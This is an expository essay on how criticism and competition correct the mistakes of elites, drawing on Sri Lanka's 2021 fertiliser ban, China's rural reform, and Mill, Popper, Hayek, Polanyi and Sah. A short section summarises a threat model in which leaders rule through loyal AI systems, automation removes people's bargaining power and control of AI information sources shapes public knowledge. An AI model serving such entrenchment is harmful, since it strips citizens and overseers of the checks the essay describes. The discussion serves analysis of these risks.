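# Whether criticism and competition correct the mistakes of the powerful, and how advanced AI could concentrate or spread power

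## What centralised and distributed power mean, and what counts as an elite error

In every large society, a small number of people make decisions that bind everyone else, and some of those decisions turn out badly. Political theorists and economists have long disagreed about which societies correct such mistakes best. Some argue that societies find their mistakes sooner when they spread decisions among many people and let them criticise and compete with those in charge. Others argue that dividing power wastes effort and blocks good decisions along with bad ones, and that a capable central authority can change course faster than many rivals can. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, could change conditions that both sides take for granted.

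A government that believes in a new farming method can order every farmer to adopt it at once, or it can let districts choose and watch how the early adopters fare. Sri Lanka took the first course in 2021. On 22 April President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides, which took legal effect two weeks later. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that official policy had been gradual until then, and that as late as September 2020 the agriculture minister planned to raise the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% over three years. The government lifted the ban on 24 November. According to *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026), fertiliser imports had fallen by more than 99% within four months, and rice yields in the main growing season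 fell by about 25% after allowing for weather.

China came closer to the second course around 1980. Communes held the farmland. Du Runsheng, who drafted many of the Communist Party's rural policy documents, proposed that households farm plots under contract and keep whatever they grew beyond their obligations. Du recalls in *The Course of China's Rural Reform* that the leadership first confined the system to poor regions, then let middling regions choose, while advanced ones kept a more collective arrangement. By the second year the poor areas had enough to eat, which won over most doubters. National grain output rose from about 300 billion kilograms in 1978 to 400 billion in 1984.

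### Elites, power, criticism and competition

An elite consists of the people whose decisions bind or strongly affect many others, such as rulers, senior officials, heads of large firms and leading experts. Wealth or prestige alone does not qualify anyone. Higley (2006), in *Democracy and Elites*, limits the term to the principal decision-makers of a society's largest or most pivotal organisations, and cites estimates of about 10,000 such people in the United States, 5,000 in countries like France or Australia, and perhaps 2,000 in Denmark or Norway. Leading experts fit Higley's definition only if they run such an organisation. The wider definition used here includes them because, for example, a ministry may routinely follow an agronomist's advice.

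*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even over the resistance of others. Power is centralised when only a few people can make consequential decisions without another's permission, and distributed when many can. Permission matters here because many people can take part in a decision that none of them can make alone. If ten bodies must all consent to a new farming method, for example, no district can try it on its own. Requiring all ten to consent will tend to block good projects along with bad ones, whereas letting any district go ahead will lead to more of both.

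Criticism means telling decision-makers or the public that a decision is wrong. Competition means that rivals try different things, and people, money, votes or territory move to those that do better. A country can have either without the other. A free press can attack a national fertiliser policy even when there is no other policy to compare it with, and districts under strict censorship can still try different methods and gain or lose farmers as a result.

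### Errors of judgement and errors of interest

Elite errors include errors of judgement, where a decision fails by the elite's own stated aims, and errors of interest, where a decision serves the elite at other people's expense. The two kinds need different remedies.

The fertiliser ban looks mainly like an error of judgement. Its official purpose was to protect public health, above all from a kidney disease of unknown cause in and around the North Central region. It was also meant to save foreign currency, which was running out; fertiliser imports and subsidies cost about $400 million a year. Drechsel and colleagues found no study that justified a nationwide ban on health grounds, though they accept that a government may act before the proof is complete. The ban also failed to save foreign currency. Ghose and colleagues estimate that it reduced agricultural exports by $596 million, and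 the substitutes for chemical fertiliser were expensive. Urea for the rice crop had cost about $114 million a year, while Drechsel and colleagues estimate that seaweed fertiliser from China would have cost $272 million just to cover what local compost, manure and straw could not supply.

This kind of evidence can help a minister who wants good harvests but has misjudged how to get them. It would do little to influence a hypothetical minister who owned a compost company and profited from the ban, because that minister would already know the facts. In that case, somebody needs the power to block the decision or dismiss the minister. Dismissing a minister who does not know the facts, however, will not correct the mistake if the successor does not know them either.

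*Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes two ways of thinking about politics that match this distinction. "Mistake theorists" treat politics like medicine, where everybody wants the patient to recover and open debate finds the cure. "Conflict theorists" treat it as a war between blocs, where the better organised side wins and debate plays a minor part. Alexander thought the mistake view was probably more useful in general, but he had come to doubt that officials are good people who only need the right facts.

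It seems unwise to adopt either habit wholesale for elite errors. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of error they are seeing, because a self-serving elite will claim that its policy is sincerely meant to serve the public. An error of judgement can also turn into an error of interest, because a leader who has made an honest mistake then has a personal reason to hide it. After that, better information may not be enough to correct it.

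### Who decides, who knows, who pays, and who can remove whom

Calling a whole country or company centralised is rarely useful, because power can be concentrated in one respect and dispersed in another. One group may hold decision rights, meaning the authority to decide how an asset, a budget or an organisation is used, while another has the relevant knowledge and a third bears the losses.

| | Who decides | Who knows | Who pays for a mistake | Who can remove whom |
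|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise chain | Head office sets the product and brand; the franchisee hires staff and runs the outlet | Franchisees know their customers; head office sees sales across all outlets | The franchisee, then head office through lost fees | Head office can end a franchise contract; franchisees cannot dismiss head office |
| Federal state | National and state governments, each in its own field | Officials and residents at both levels | Mostly residents of the state that erred, or everyone if the national government did | Voters remove each government separately; a US president cannot dismiss a governor |
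| One-party state with strong provinces | The centre sets the line; provinces decide much of how and how fast to follow it | Villagers and local officials | Mostly villagers | The centre appoints and purges provincial leaders; villagers remove nobody |

The last column can cancel the effect of the others. A Chinese province around 1980 had wide practical freedom over farming, and Du's account suggests that provinces and villages used it to choose what suited them. But in *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour*, Unger reports interviews held in Hong Kong in mid-1983 with 28 emigrants who had just returned from long visits to their home villages in 11 provinces. Twenty-four said that officials far above the village had made the decision alone. Villagers and their local cadres had taken the initiative in only two cases. Central leaders had signalled that they wanted relaxation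 without saying clearly how much. Provincial leaders, who remembered the purges of the 1960s and 1970s, watched one another and ordered the change to avoid differing from the others. By the end of 1983, 97.8% of production teams had handed their land to households.

Twenty-eight emigrants are a small and unrepresentative sample, and Du, who helped design the policy, had reason to remember it as the people's choice. But the two accounts agree that household farming began in a few very poor places where food was short. A real trial probably came first, followed by a rush of imitation. The rush spread a policy that worked, but the same fear of standing out would have spread a bad one just as fast, as it did in the Great Leap Forward two decades earlier. Correlated errors are mistakes that different decision-makers tend to make together. They remove much of the benefit of having many decision-makers,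 because no one is left doing something else.

### The four steps of error correction

To correct an error, people must notice it, report it to those who can act, reverse the decision, and learn enough to avoid repeating it. Efforts to correct the Sri Lankan ban had problems at each of these steps.

Farmers could notice the mistake more easily than ministers could. In early July 2021, while old stocks of fertiliser were still running down, the Colombo think tank Verité Research telephoned 1,042 farmers. *Organic Fertiliser Transition in Sri Lanka* (Abeysinghe, Amarasekara and colleagues, 2021) reports that 85% expected a smaller harvest if they could not use chemicals, and that half of all the farmers expected to lose more than 40% of their crop. Yet 64% agreed that the country should move to fully organic farming, so a minister could have read the survey as approval. The farmers objected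 to the speed of the change, and 78% of those who supported the goal wanted more than a year to reach it. A national harvest figure would have settled the matter, but only after the damage was done.

Reporting broke down more clearly. Ada Derana's *Agri. Minister instructs to remove Prof. Buddhi Marambe from posts* (2021) reports that the agriculture minister ordered the dismissal of the crop scientist who chaired the ministry's policy planning committee, reportedly for criticising the organic programme. According to Daily Mirror's *Prof. Buddhi Marambe removed from all positions with immediate effect*, the ministry said in its notice that Marambe had for several years been a director of a company that sold chemical fertiliser. This accusation of a conflict of interest is relevant to judging an adviser, but it has no bearing on whether the crops would fail. Other officials could also see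 what had happened to a colleague who spoke up.

The government lifted the ban in November, after protests by farmers, early reports of falling harvests and strong pressure from the plantation companies. But fertiliser remained scarce because importers needed bank guarantees, which they could not get while foreign currency was short. Drechsel and colleagues date the slow recovery to 2023, after the International Monetary Fund had approved a $3 billion loan. RSIS (2022), a Singapore school of international studies, adds that the government did not restore the subsidies that had made fertiliser affordable. By Du's account, Deng Xiaoping had considered the problem of reversal in advance, and approved household farming in hardship regions partly because they could simply return to the collective if the trial failed.

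A government can also reverse a decision without learning from it. In January 2022, after the ban had ended, Rajapaksa sacked a state minister who had criticised it on television. The president's office gave no reason, but the minister blamed those remarks, according to AP's *Sri Lanka leader sacks minister who criticized farm policy* (2022). Rajapaksa did not publicly admit that the ban was a mistake until April, when he also said the government should have approached the IMF much earlier (Farzan, 2022, *Sri Lankan President admits suspending chemical fertilizer was a mistake*). By June inflation had reached 54.6%, and in July an uprising forced him from office. The ban was only one of several causes, as heavy debts and the loss of tourism during the pandemic had brought the country close to bankruptcy before it.

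A nationwide order also makes it harder to learn from a mistake, because no region is left without the policy for comparison. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban covered every district, so researchers had to compare exporters whose crops needed a lot of fertiliser with exporters whose crops needed little, and estimate the rest with an economic model. It remains unclear how much of the lost harvest was due to the simultaneous ban on pesticides. China's staged reform allowed more comparisons, but its effects were also mixed with those of another change. The state began paying farmers higher prices in 1979 and 1980, and Unger attributes much of the early rise in rural incomes to that.

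A district trial would have helped Sri Lanka, but it would not have accurately predicted the effect on the whole country. When fertiliser disappears everywhere, farm wages fall and crop prices rise, and farmers adjust in ways that limit the damage. Ghose and colleagues calculate that yields respond 20–50% less to fertiliser once these adjustments are counted, so a small trial would have exaggerated the damage. It could also have hidden some of the damage, because a single organic district can buy compost from its neighbours, while a whole country going organic runs out of straw and manure. Drechsel and colleagues found that even with years of investment, Sri Lanka could not have produced enough organic fertiliser for its rice alone.

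### Exit and voice

People who suffer from a bad decision can respond with what Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, calls exit or voice. Exit means leaving or taking one's business elsewhere, and voice means complaining while remaining a member or customer, in the hope of improvement. The economist Helper quotes Hirschman's broader 1970 definition of voice as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". Criticism is thus a form of voice. Competition depends on exit, because a better rival gains nothing unless people can switch to it.

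Criticism and competition can work against each other. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* traces this idea to a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though trucks competed with them. Hirschman argued that the trucks had drawn away the angriest customers, who would otherwise have complained the loudest.

Hirschman found a purer case among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families would leave a chief who demanded too much or failed to find food, and join a band that seemed better run. He argues that people have little need to develop voice when leaving is that easy. Those who stay don't always learn from a departure. After a quarrel, they may just be glad to see the others go. A band that loses members to a better-managed neighbour has more reason to improve, although Hirschman had to infer this because the anthropologists had recorded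 little about how the losing bands responded.

Exit is also easier for some people than for others. In the model that Ghose and colleagues built, the fertiliser ban cost farmers the equivalent of 19.5% of their income, while workers who could move into manufacturing lost only 0.7%. Farmers could not take their land with them. Some abandoned it, and many more protested. Their protest is weak evidence against the idea that complaints have influence only when backed by a threat to leave, because people who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organise. The evidence is weak because the plantation companies were also complaining, and they earned some of the foreign currency that the government badly needed.

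### Why AI reopens the question

Sri Lanka's rulers could not do without other people's cooperation for long. Farmers had tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot easily put into words or data, and the ministry could not grow rice without it. The country also needed the farmers' labour, and the president needed officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

Advanced AI could weaken each of these ties. Stead and Hobbs describe how a head of state or a company's leader might act through loyal AI systems without needing a coalition of senior officials or executives, and how automation could remove the bargaining power people get from their work or military service. Whoever controls the AI systems that people get their information from could also shape what the public knows. Stead and Hobbs worry most about entrenchment, in which someone becomes so secure that later mistakes can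 no longer remove them from power. They describe these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely each one is. AI could also help people challenge the powerful, for instance by letting a farmers' association check a ministry's nitrogen calculations before the planting season.

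## The case that criticism and competition correct elite mistakes

A farmers' association that finds a mistake in a ministry's calculations can correct little unless it is free to publish the finding and the ministry has some reason to care. Four writers gave classic accounts of when such checks work. In 1859 the English philosopher Mill, in *On Liberty*, defended the freedom to express even false opinions. The philosopher Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, asked how citizens can limit the damage that bad rulers do. The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that markets use knowledge no planner could collect. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, described in *The Republic of Science* (1962) how scientists coordinate their work without a director. None of the four set out the whole argument, but their claims fit together:

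1. Elites are fallible, even when they are able and mean well. Mill and Popper both start here.
2. Other people hold knowledge that would reveal the error. This is Hayek's main contribution.
3. Those people can speak or act without the elite's permission. Mill defends the freedom to speak, and Hayek and Polanyi the freedom to act.
4. The results of a decision are visible, and people can tell who was responsible. Popper supplies most of this premise.
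5. Failure costs the decision-maker power or resources. Popper covers the loss of office, and Hayek the loss of income.
6. Others can copy what worked. Hayek explains this for producers and Polanyi for scientists.

If all six premises hold, people outside the elite can find its mistakes and either get them reversed or move to something better. This doesn't require anyone at the top to be unusually wise. The claim is only that this process works better than the alternatives. Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, called dismissing a government by majority vote a very imperfect procedure, but the best that anyone had invented so far.

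Hayek doubted that anyone could test such a claim directly. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, he pointed out that people hold contests only when they do not know the winner beforehand. An observer who does not know what there was to discover cannot say how much of it competition missed. Researchers can still compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not. Hayek thought the history of civilisation strongly favoured competition, but he did not make that comparison in the lecture.

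Three invented cases can show where the premises hold. A company sells a washing machine whose bearings wear out after two years. A parliament doubles the cigarette tax to raise money, but so many smokers switch to smuggled cigarettes that revenue falls. A government invades a neighbouring country expecting to win in three weeks, and its army is still fighting two years later.

### Fallible elites and scattered knowledge

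Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes their own infallibility. Some of his contemporaries replied that rulers could suppress an opinion as harmful without judging whether it was true. Mill answered that people can dispute whether an opinion is harmful just as they can dispute whether it is true, so the censor is still claiming to be infallible. His example was the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who had better grounds than almost any other ruler for thinking himself enlightened but still persecuted the Christians.

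Mill accepted that governments have to act on opinions that might be wrong. He thought they could rely on an opinion because it had survived every attempt to refute it, but they could not forbid those attempts. On this view, the government in the example could go to war on its best judgement, but if it jailed the people who disputed that judgement, it would no longer have grounds for trusting it.

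Popper applied the same modesty to constitutions. Political philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule, and had answered with phrases such as "the best" or "the wisest". Popper thought these answers useless because nobody has a reliable way to find such people and put them in charge. In a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and reality in society*, he had already remarked that excellent leaders come only by luck. He therefore asked how people can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. By 1988 he was asking more specifically how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He also argued that no ruler had ever held unchecked power, since even a tyrant depends on secret police and hangmen and must make concessions to them. He expected this to remain true as long as no single person could gather enough physical power to dominate everyone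 else.

Most people accept that elites make mistakes, but it is less obvious that anyone else knows better. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, although someone must first choose them well. But economic decisions also depend on what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change constantly, and officials lose them when they compile statistics, because they must combine things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make many decisions.

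In his 1968 lecture he added that much of this knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities, which people could not fully describe to a government agency. He accepted that an economy could produce more if someone could gather everybody's knowledge in one place and enter it into a computer. He knew of no way to do that, but advanced AI might provide one.

Hayek's point is strongest for facts that many people come across in their daily work, and weaker where the decisive facts are secret. The washing machine's owners and repairers will know about the bearings before head office does, and shopkeepers near the border will notice the smuggling before the finance ministry has its annual figures. Outsiders know less about the war. Soldiers can tell that an attack has stalled, but perhaps only the government knows what the enemy has offered in secret talks.

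### Freedom to speak and freedom to act

People who know about an error can do little if they need permission from those who made it. Popper explained in 1940 why this is a problem even for a benevolent dictator. Authoritarian rulers have to discourage criticism, so they seldom hear complaints and can hardly find out whether their measures are working as intended. The problem is worse for a dictator who is rebuilding the whole of society, because so large a project causes many people years of hardship. The dictator has to ignore many unreasonable complaints, and will suppress the reasonable ones along with them.

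Mill also wanted to protect mistaken critics, because they may be partly right and because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. For example, opponents of the cigarette tax might wrongly blame it for a rise in burglaries but still prompt ministers to look at the smuggling.

Polanyi was more concerned with the freedom to act. He imagined helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group achieves no more than that person could alone. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi thought scientists do the same when they publish their results and choose their own problems in response to what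 others have published.

Polanyi had also watched an attempt to improve on this. In 1945 the committee responsible for university grants in Britain asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. Its proposal for a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached him at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot effectively improve on scientists' own choices. It proves much less than that, because the Royal Society's panels could only make recommendations, and Polanyi, for one, had thought the exercise pointless from the start. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about outside influence on science seriously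 but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

A manufacturer can sell a better washing machine without its rival's permission, but a citizen can't try out a different cigarette tax, and nobody can run a second version of a war alongside the first. A country therefore relies mostly on speech and elections to correct mistakes in its laws and wars, unless its government lets regions try different rules.

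### Visible results and clear responsibility

Critics also need results to point to, which is partly why Popper recommended piecemeal reform. If a government changes one institution at a time instead of everything at once, people can see what each change did and adjust it before it does great damage. Leaders also grow attached to a grand plan for which people have already made sacrifices. Popper hoped that piecemeal reform would encourage politicians to look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away.

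Defenders of sweeping reform objected that small experiments reveal little about a whole society. Popper partly agreed, and thought a socialist experiment in an isolated village would have little value. He used "small experiment" to mean a change to one institution, such as a new tax or a new kind of insurance, while ordinary life continues around it.

This definition is hard to apply. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban changed a single policy, but it was risky and hard to undo. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper himself at first regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. It seems better to judge a policy by how much damage its failure would do and how quickly the government could reverse it than by how many institutions it involves.

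People must also know whom to blame. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on a government fully responsible for its record. He therefore preferred a system with two main parties to proportional representation, which tends to produce coalitions. Each coalition partner can blame the others for its decisions, and a small party can keep a government in office after most voters have rejected it. Britain and the United States were his models. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he overlooked how often the two American parties split control of the presidency and Congress, which makes it hard for voters to tell which is responsible.

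When a decision requires the consent of many people, it is harder to hold any one of them responsible for it, which is a problem for people who want to distribute power.

A washing machine carries its maker's name, so disappointed buyers know which brand to avoid. But a finance minister can blame a fall in revenue on a recession, and a general can blame a stalled invasion on an ally. Experience alone will not settle such disputes. Mill thought people correct their mistakes through both experience and discussion, because discussion is needed to show how to interpret the experience.

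### The cost of failure and the spread of success

Decision-makers who lose nothing by a mistake can ignore it even after critics have proved it was one. Rulers who make mistakes can lose office in elections, and producers who make them can lose customers to competitors. Hayek admitted that people's losses in a market do not match their faults. Prices change for reasons unrelated to the people they affect, so a careful firm can fail and a careless one can prosper. A single bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the managers made a mistake. Competition still helps across many firms, as production moves to those that can make a product more cheaply.

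The threat of losing office can even delay correction. A leader who expects to lose office if the war ends badly may continue it, because another year offers some chance of victory and the soldiers bear most of the risk. With the cigarette tax, the threat may be too weak to matter, because the tax is one of many issues at an election and a government can get it wrong and lose hardly any votes.

One person's discovery can benefit everybody if others copy it. Hayek thought copying usually takes some pressure, since most people would rather keep their habits. A few producers try a new method, and the rest must imitate them or lose income. He called competition "a kind of impersonal coercion" that changes behaviour in ways no command could. He also warned that a majority with the power to stop the first few experimenters would block the whole process.

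Scientists face a different pressure, because they need one another's published results to make their own discoveries. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has applied similar reasoning to what he calls a market for ideas. Companies can take apart a rival's better washing machine, and a finance ministry can study tax rates abroad. Generals have less to copy, because wars are rarer and vary more.

Producers copy whatever is profitable, which may not be good for everyone else. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) makes a related objection to Hayek, arguing that competition to innovate has ambiguous effects on the common good because nobody can predict the consequences of innovations.

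### Correction by persuasion and by replacement

An elite's mistake can end when someone persuades the elite or replaces it. Mill wrote mainly about persuasion, but he did not expect it to work on the most committed people. He thought that open argument often makes partisans more stubborn, and that it does good by influencing calmer bystanders. If those bystanders are voters or customers, they can replace the partisans.

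Replacement does not require any elite to admit a mistake. Buyers can switch to another brand while the company still believes its bearings are good. An opposition that was always against the war can win an election and end it, even if the defeated ministers insist that victory was near. Replacement can therefore deal with mistakes that elites make out of self-interest, which argument seldom corrects, as well as mistakes of judgement.

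Replacement is also wasteful. The washing machine company may have made excellent motors, and a new government may abandon good policies along with bad ones. The losers do not always learn from losing, although Popper thought they often do in a two-party system. A party that loses two or three elections in a row may search frantically for new ideas, which he considered healthy, but he named no party that had done so.

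Science relies more on persuasion. Polanyi observed that each scientist can judge only a small field and the areas next to it. These areas overlap, so chains of scientists who trust their neighbours' judgement connect all of science, with nobody at the top. Together they decide what to publish and whom to appoint, and they tend to reject whatever seems implausible. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transmit astonishing amounts of energy to it. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they neither believed the results nor thought the experiments worth repeating, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring them.

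Polanyi accepted that the same habit sometimes suppresses good work for a time. Planck discovered quantum theory in 1900, and by Polanyi's account it took eleven years to be finally accepted. Polanyi thought the risk worth taking, because journals would otherwise fill with work by cranks and frauds. Mill's principle allows this, since a journal that declines a paper does not stop its author from publishing it elsewhere. The danger is greater when the same few people control journals, university posts and grants, because a dissenter then needs their permission in practice.

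### Why voters and consumers need not be wise

Popper quoted the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone is able to judge it. Voters who have lived under a government have felt the effects of its decisions, which gives them at least some qualification to judge it. Popper did not claim that majorities are always or even usually right, so his case does not depend on the jury theorem, a mathematical result about when a majority is more reliable than its individual members.

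Voters need only a little judgement to reduce the time that bad governments spend in office. Suppose that half of all governments that come to power are bad, and that voters dismiss a bad government at 60% of elections and a good one at 40%. A bad government then lasts 1/0.6 terms on average, or about 1.7, while a good one lasts 1/0.4, or 2.5. Bad governments therefore hold office 40% of the time, compared with half if voters decided by tossing a coin. Even with a coin toss, each bad government would last only two terms on average, whereas a bad dictator might rule for life.

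The calculation assumes that defeated governments leave, and that a bad one cannot do irreparable harm in a single term. War can make the second assumption false, because a later vote cannot undo a military defeat. The citizens of ancient Athens decided on war and peace in an open assembly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, demagogues persuaded them to back ill-advised campaigns that ultimately led to Sparta's victory in 404 BC.

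Consumers can manage with even less knowledge. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know the cause. Someone replacing a washing machine likewise needs to know only that the last one broke too soon and what the alternatives cost. Not every buyer has to compare brands, as long as enough do to affect the manufacturer's profits.

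### Where the argument needs honest information

Voters and consumers can do without wisdom only if the information they receive is roughly accurate. If false reports reversed the percentages in the calculation, voters would dismiss good governments at 60% of elections and bad ones at 40%. Bad governments would then hold office 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the country chose them by coin toss. A government could mislead voters by hiding casualties or inventing revenue figures. It is harder to deceive people about things they experience themselves, such as a poor harvest, but a government that controls the news can still mislead them about who caused it and whether the neighbouring country did better.

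Prices can mislead people too. Hayek noted that the price system works less well as prices become more rigid. If a government holds down the price of tin during a shortage, manufacturers have no reason to use less of it, and nobody earns more by finding a substitute.

Accurate prices are not enough when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. The owner of a washing machine learns from a breakdown and can choose better next time. A patient who takes a drug with slow side effects may fall ill twenty years later and never connect the illness with the drug, so the manufacturer loses no customers. To correct that kind of mistake, somebody has to test the drug and publish the results honestly, without needing the manufacturer's permission.

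## The case for central direction, and how competition can fail

One agency can test a drug for a whole country, a trial that hardly any patient could run alone. People who favour central direction think many other decisions are like this. They expect a central authority to coordinate work that rivals would duplicate or leave undone, to act faster in an emergency, and to plan beyond the next election. They also argue that a country that concentrates power in a few posts can take great care over who fills them. Their case is stronger because competition can fail to correct mistakes, and can even cause them.

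### Coordination, speed and long horizons

Two railway companies may each have good reasons for choosing different track gauges, but trains then can't run from one network to the other. A single authority can quickly set one gauge for both. The economist Raaj Sah discusses the most ambitious version of this argument for central direction in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). Lenin hoped to run the whole of society as one office and one factory, and Soviet planners collectivised farming partly because central tractor stations could use machines on a larger scale than any household could. They expected these gains to outweigh the losses from weakening farmers' incentives.

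Sah replies that people can coordinate only by communicating, and that they make mistakes when they do. Coordination also causes delay, because each official has to wait for others to decide, and delay does more harm when conditions are changing fast.

This objection applies more to a ministry with many departments than to one person who can give an order. If a river is about to flood, an engineer who controls every sluice gate will probably do better than ten towns that each want the water to go somewhere else. But a fast decision is only useful if it is right. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban came into force so quickly that critics had little time to stop it.

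The Polish economist Oskar Lange made a more technical case for planning in the 1930s. Critics such as Hayek had argued that a socialist planner could never solve the thousands of simultaneous equations needed to find the right prices. Lange answered that the planner could find the prices by trial and error, much as a market does. For example, the state would own the brickworks and announce a price for bricks. Managers would take that price as given, use the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more brick cost as much to make as it sold for. The planner would raise the price if builders wanted more bricks than the brickworks made, and lower it if bricks piled up.

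Nearly thirty years later, Lange wrote that he would now give the equations to a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He considered markets slow and prone to cycles, but he accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. He also thought market prices a poor guide to long-term investment, because they reflect present conditions, which a large investment changes. For example, people began to want television sets only after someone had created a television industry. Lange therefore wanted planners to make the long-term investment decisions.

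Sah and Stiglitz (1985) complained in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that economists had done little scientific work on doctrines such as the supposed equivalence between Lange's kind of socialism and competitive capitalism. The equivalence concerns prices that have already settled, so it does not explain how either system would discover that a brickworks is making the wrong kind of brick, or who would then close it. Under Lange's scheme the state owns every brickworks, so nobody can try a new kind of brick without its permission, and officials who misjudge an investment do not lose their own money. A faster computer does not fully answer Hayek's objection, because people still have to supply the figures, and Hayek doubted that they could express much of what they know as figures.

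### Strong states and careful selection

South Korea and Singapore are better evidence for central direction than Lange's theory, because their governments tried it, though while keeping private firms. Scholars call a government that steers a market economy towards chosen industries a developmental state. Park Chung Hee in South Korea and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore held highly centralised power while their countries grew rich very quickly.

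Sah accepts that such leaders may have contributed a great deal, but objects to generalising from them. In the four decades before he wrote, most developing countries had highly centralised governments, usually dictatorships, and all but a handful performed poorly. Idi Amin's Uganda was as centralised as Lee's Singapore. Sah compares the choice of how far to centralise to handing a country's wealth to investment managers of unequal ability. A country that picks one manager at random can expect the same average return as one that picks fifty, but its result will vary far more. Under this model, we would expect a few spectacular successes and many failures among centralised countries.

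Sah's survey of developing countries does not prove that centralisation caused the failures, since those countries differed in many other ways. The governments of South Korea and Singapore chose industries centrally, but both countries sold much of their output to foreign buyers, who could refuse it. They still faced competition, so they are weak evidence for doing without it.

A supporter of central direction could reply that nobody should pick rulers at random. If only a few posts matter, a society can search hard for the best people to fill them. The Chinese empire selected its officials by examination for most of two millennia, and emperors sometimes supervised the candidates in person. Britain used similarly rigorous methods to choose the small civil services that ran its colonies.

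Sah agrees that selecting decision-makers by examination is better than bribery or nepotism, but he expects any such test to become less useful over time. Once candidates understand the test, more of them pass because of paid coaching rather than ability. The abilities a society needs also change faster than its examinations, and nobody can fully foresee which ones it will need next. A larger and more varied group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with the abilities needed.

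Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of appointments varies more over time when they are centralised. An able leader who fills every senior post can improve the whole organisation, but a poor one can fill those posts badly, and the appointees may then choose their own successors.

### Information cascades

Competition is supposed to help because different people try different things, but sensible people often copy one another, and then they may all make the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even when nobody is foolish, dishonest or under pressure to conform. An informational cascade begins when people do best to follow those who went before them, whatever their own information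 suggests.

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to adopt a new seed, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has privately run a test that is right two times in three. Farmers can see what earlier farmers chose but not their test results. The seed is in fact good.

- The first farmer follows their own test.
- The second farmer does the same if their test agrees with the first farmer's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin.
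- If the first two have both rejected the seed, the third farmer should reject it too, even after a favourable test. The two rejections are stronger evidence than one test.
- The fourth farmer knows that the third would have rejected the seed in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth farmer is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

The first two tests are both wrong in one in nine cases (1/3 × 1/3). In another one in nine cases, the first test is wrong and the second is right, but the second farmer copies the first because of the coin toss. So in two in nine cases, the farmers are stuck with the wrong choice after two decisions, even if every later test is right. In another two in nine cases, the first two farmers make different choices, and the process starts again with the third. Counting these restarts, the farmers reject a good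 seed two times in seven, or about 29% of the time.

A farmer who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others has hardly helped. If 101 farmers had instead shared their test results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Respected experts can make the problem worse. In the model, if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies that choice, so the group never learns what the others knew. The group would do better if its experts chose last, though Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to see how that order would arise on its own.

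The best reply is that cascades break easily. Because a cascade rests on information from only a few early people, one public test can make people use their own judgement again, even if the test is slightly less reliable than a single farmer's judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. The figure rises to 86% if an average of one signal becomes public over the whole sequence, and to 98% if an average of ten do.

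One possible example of a cascade comes from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could choose a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None grew it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The case shows how quickly people can abandon a popular choice once they have new information.

Published evidence is therefore more useful than another competitor who just copies the others. But weak evidence published too early can do harm by starting a cascade of its own. Bikhchandani and colleagues suspect that sketchy early reports about oat bran did this.

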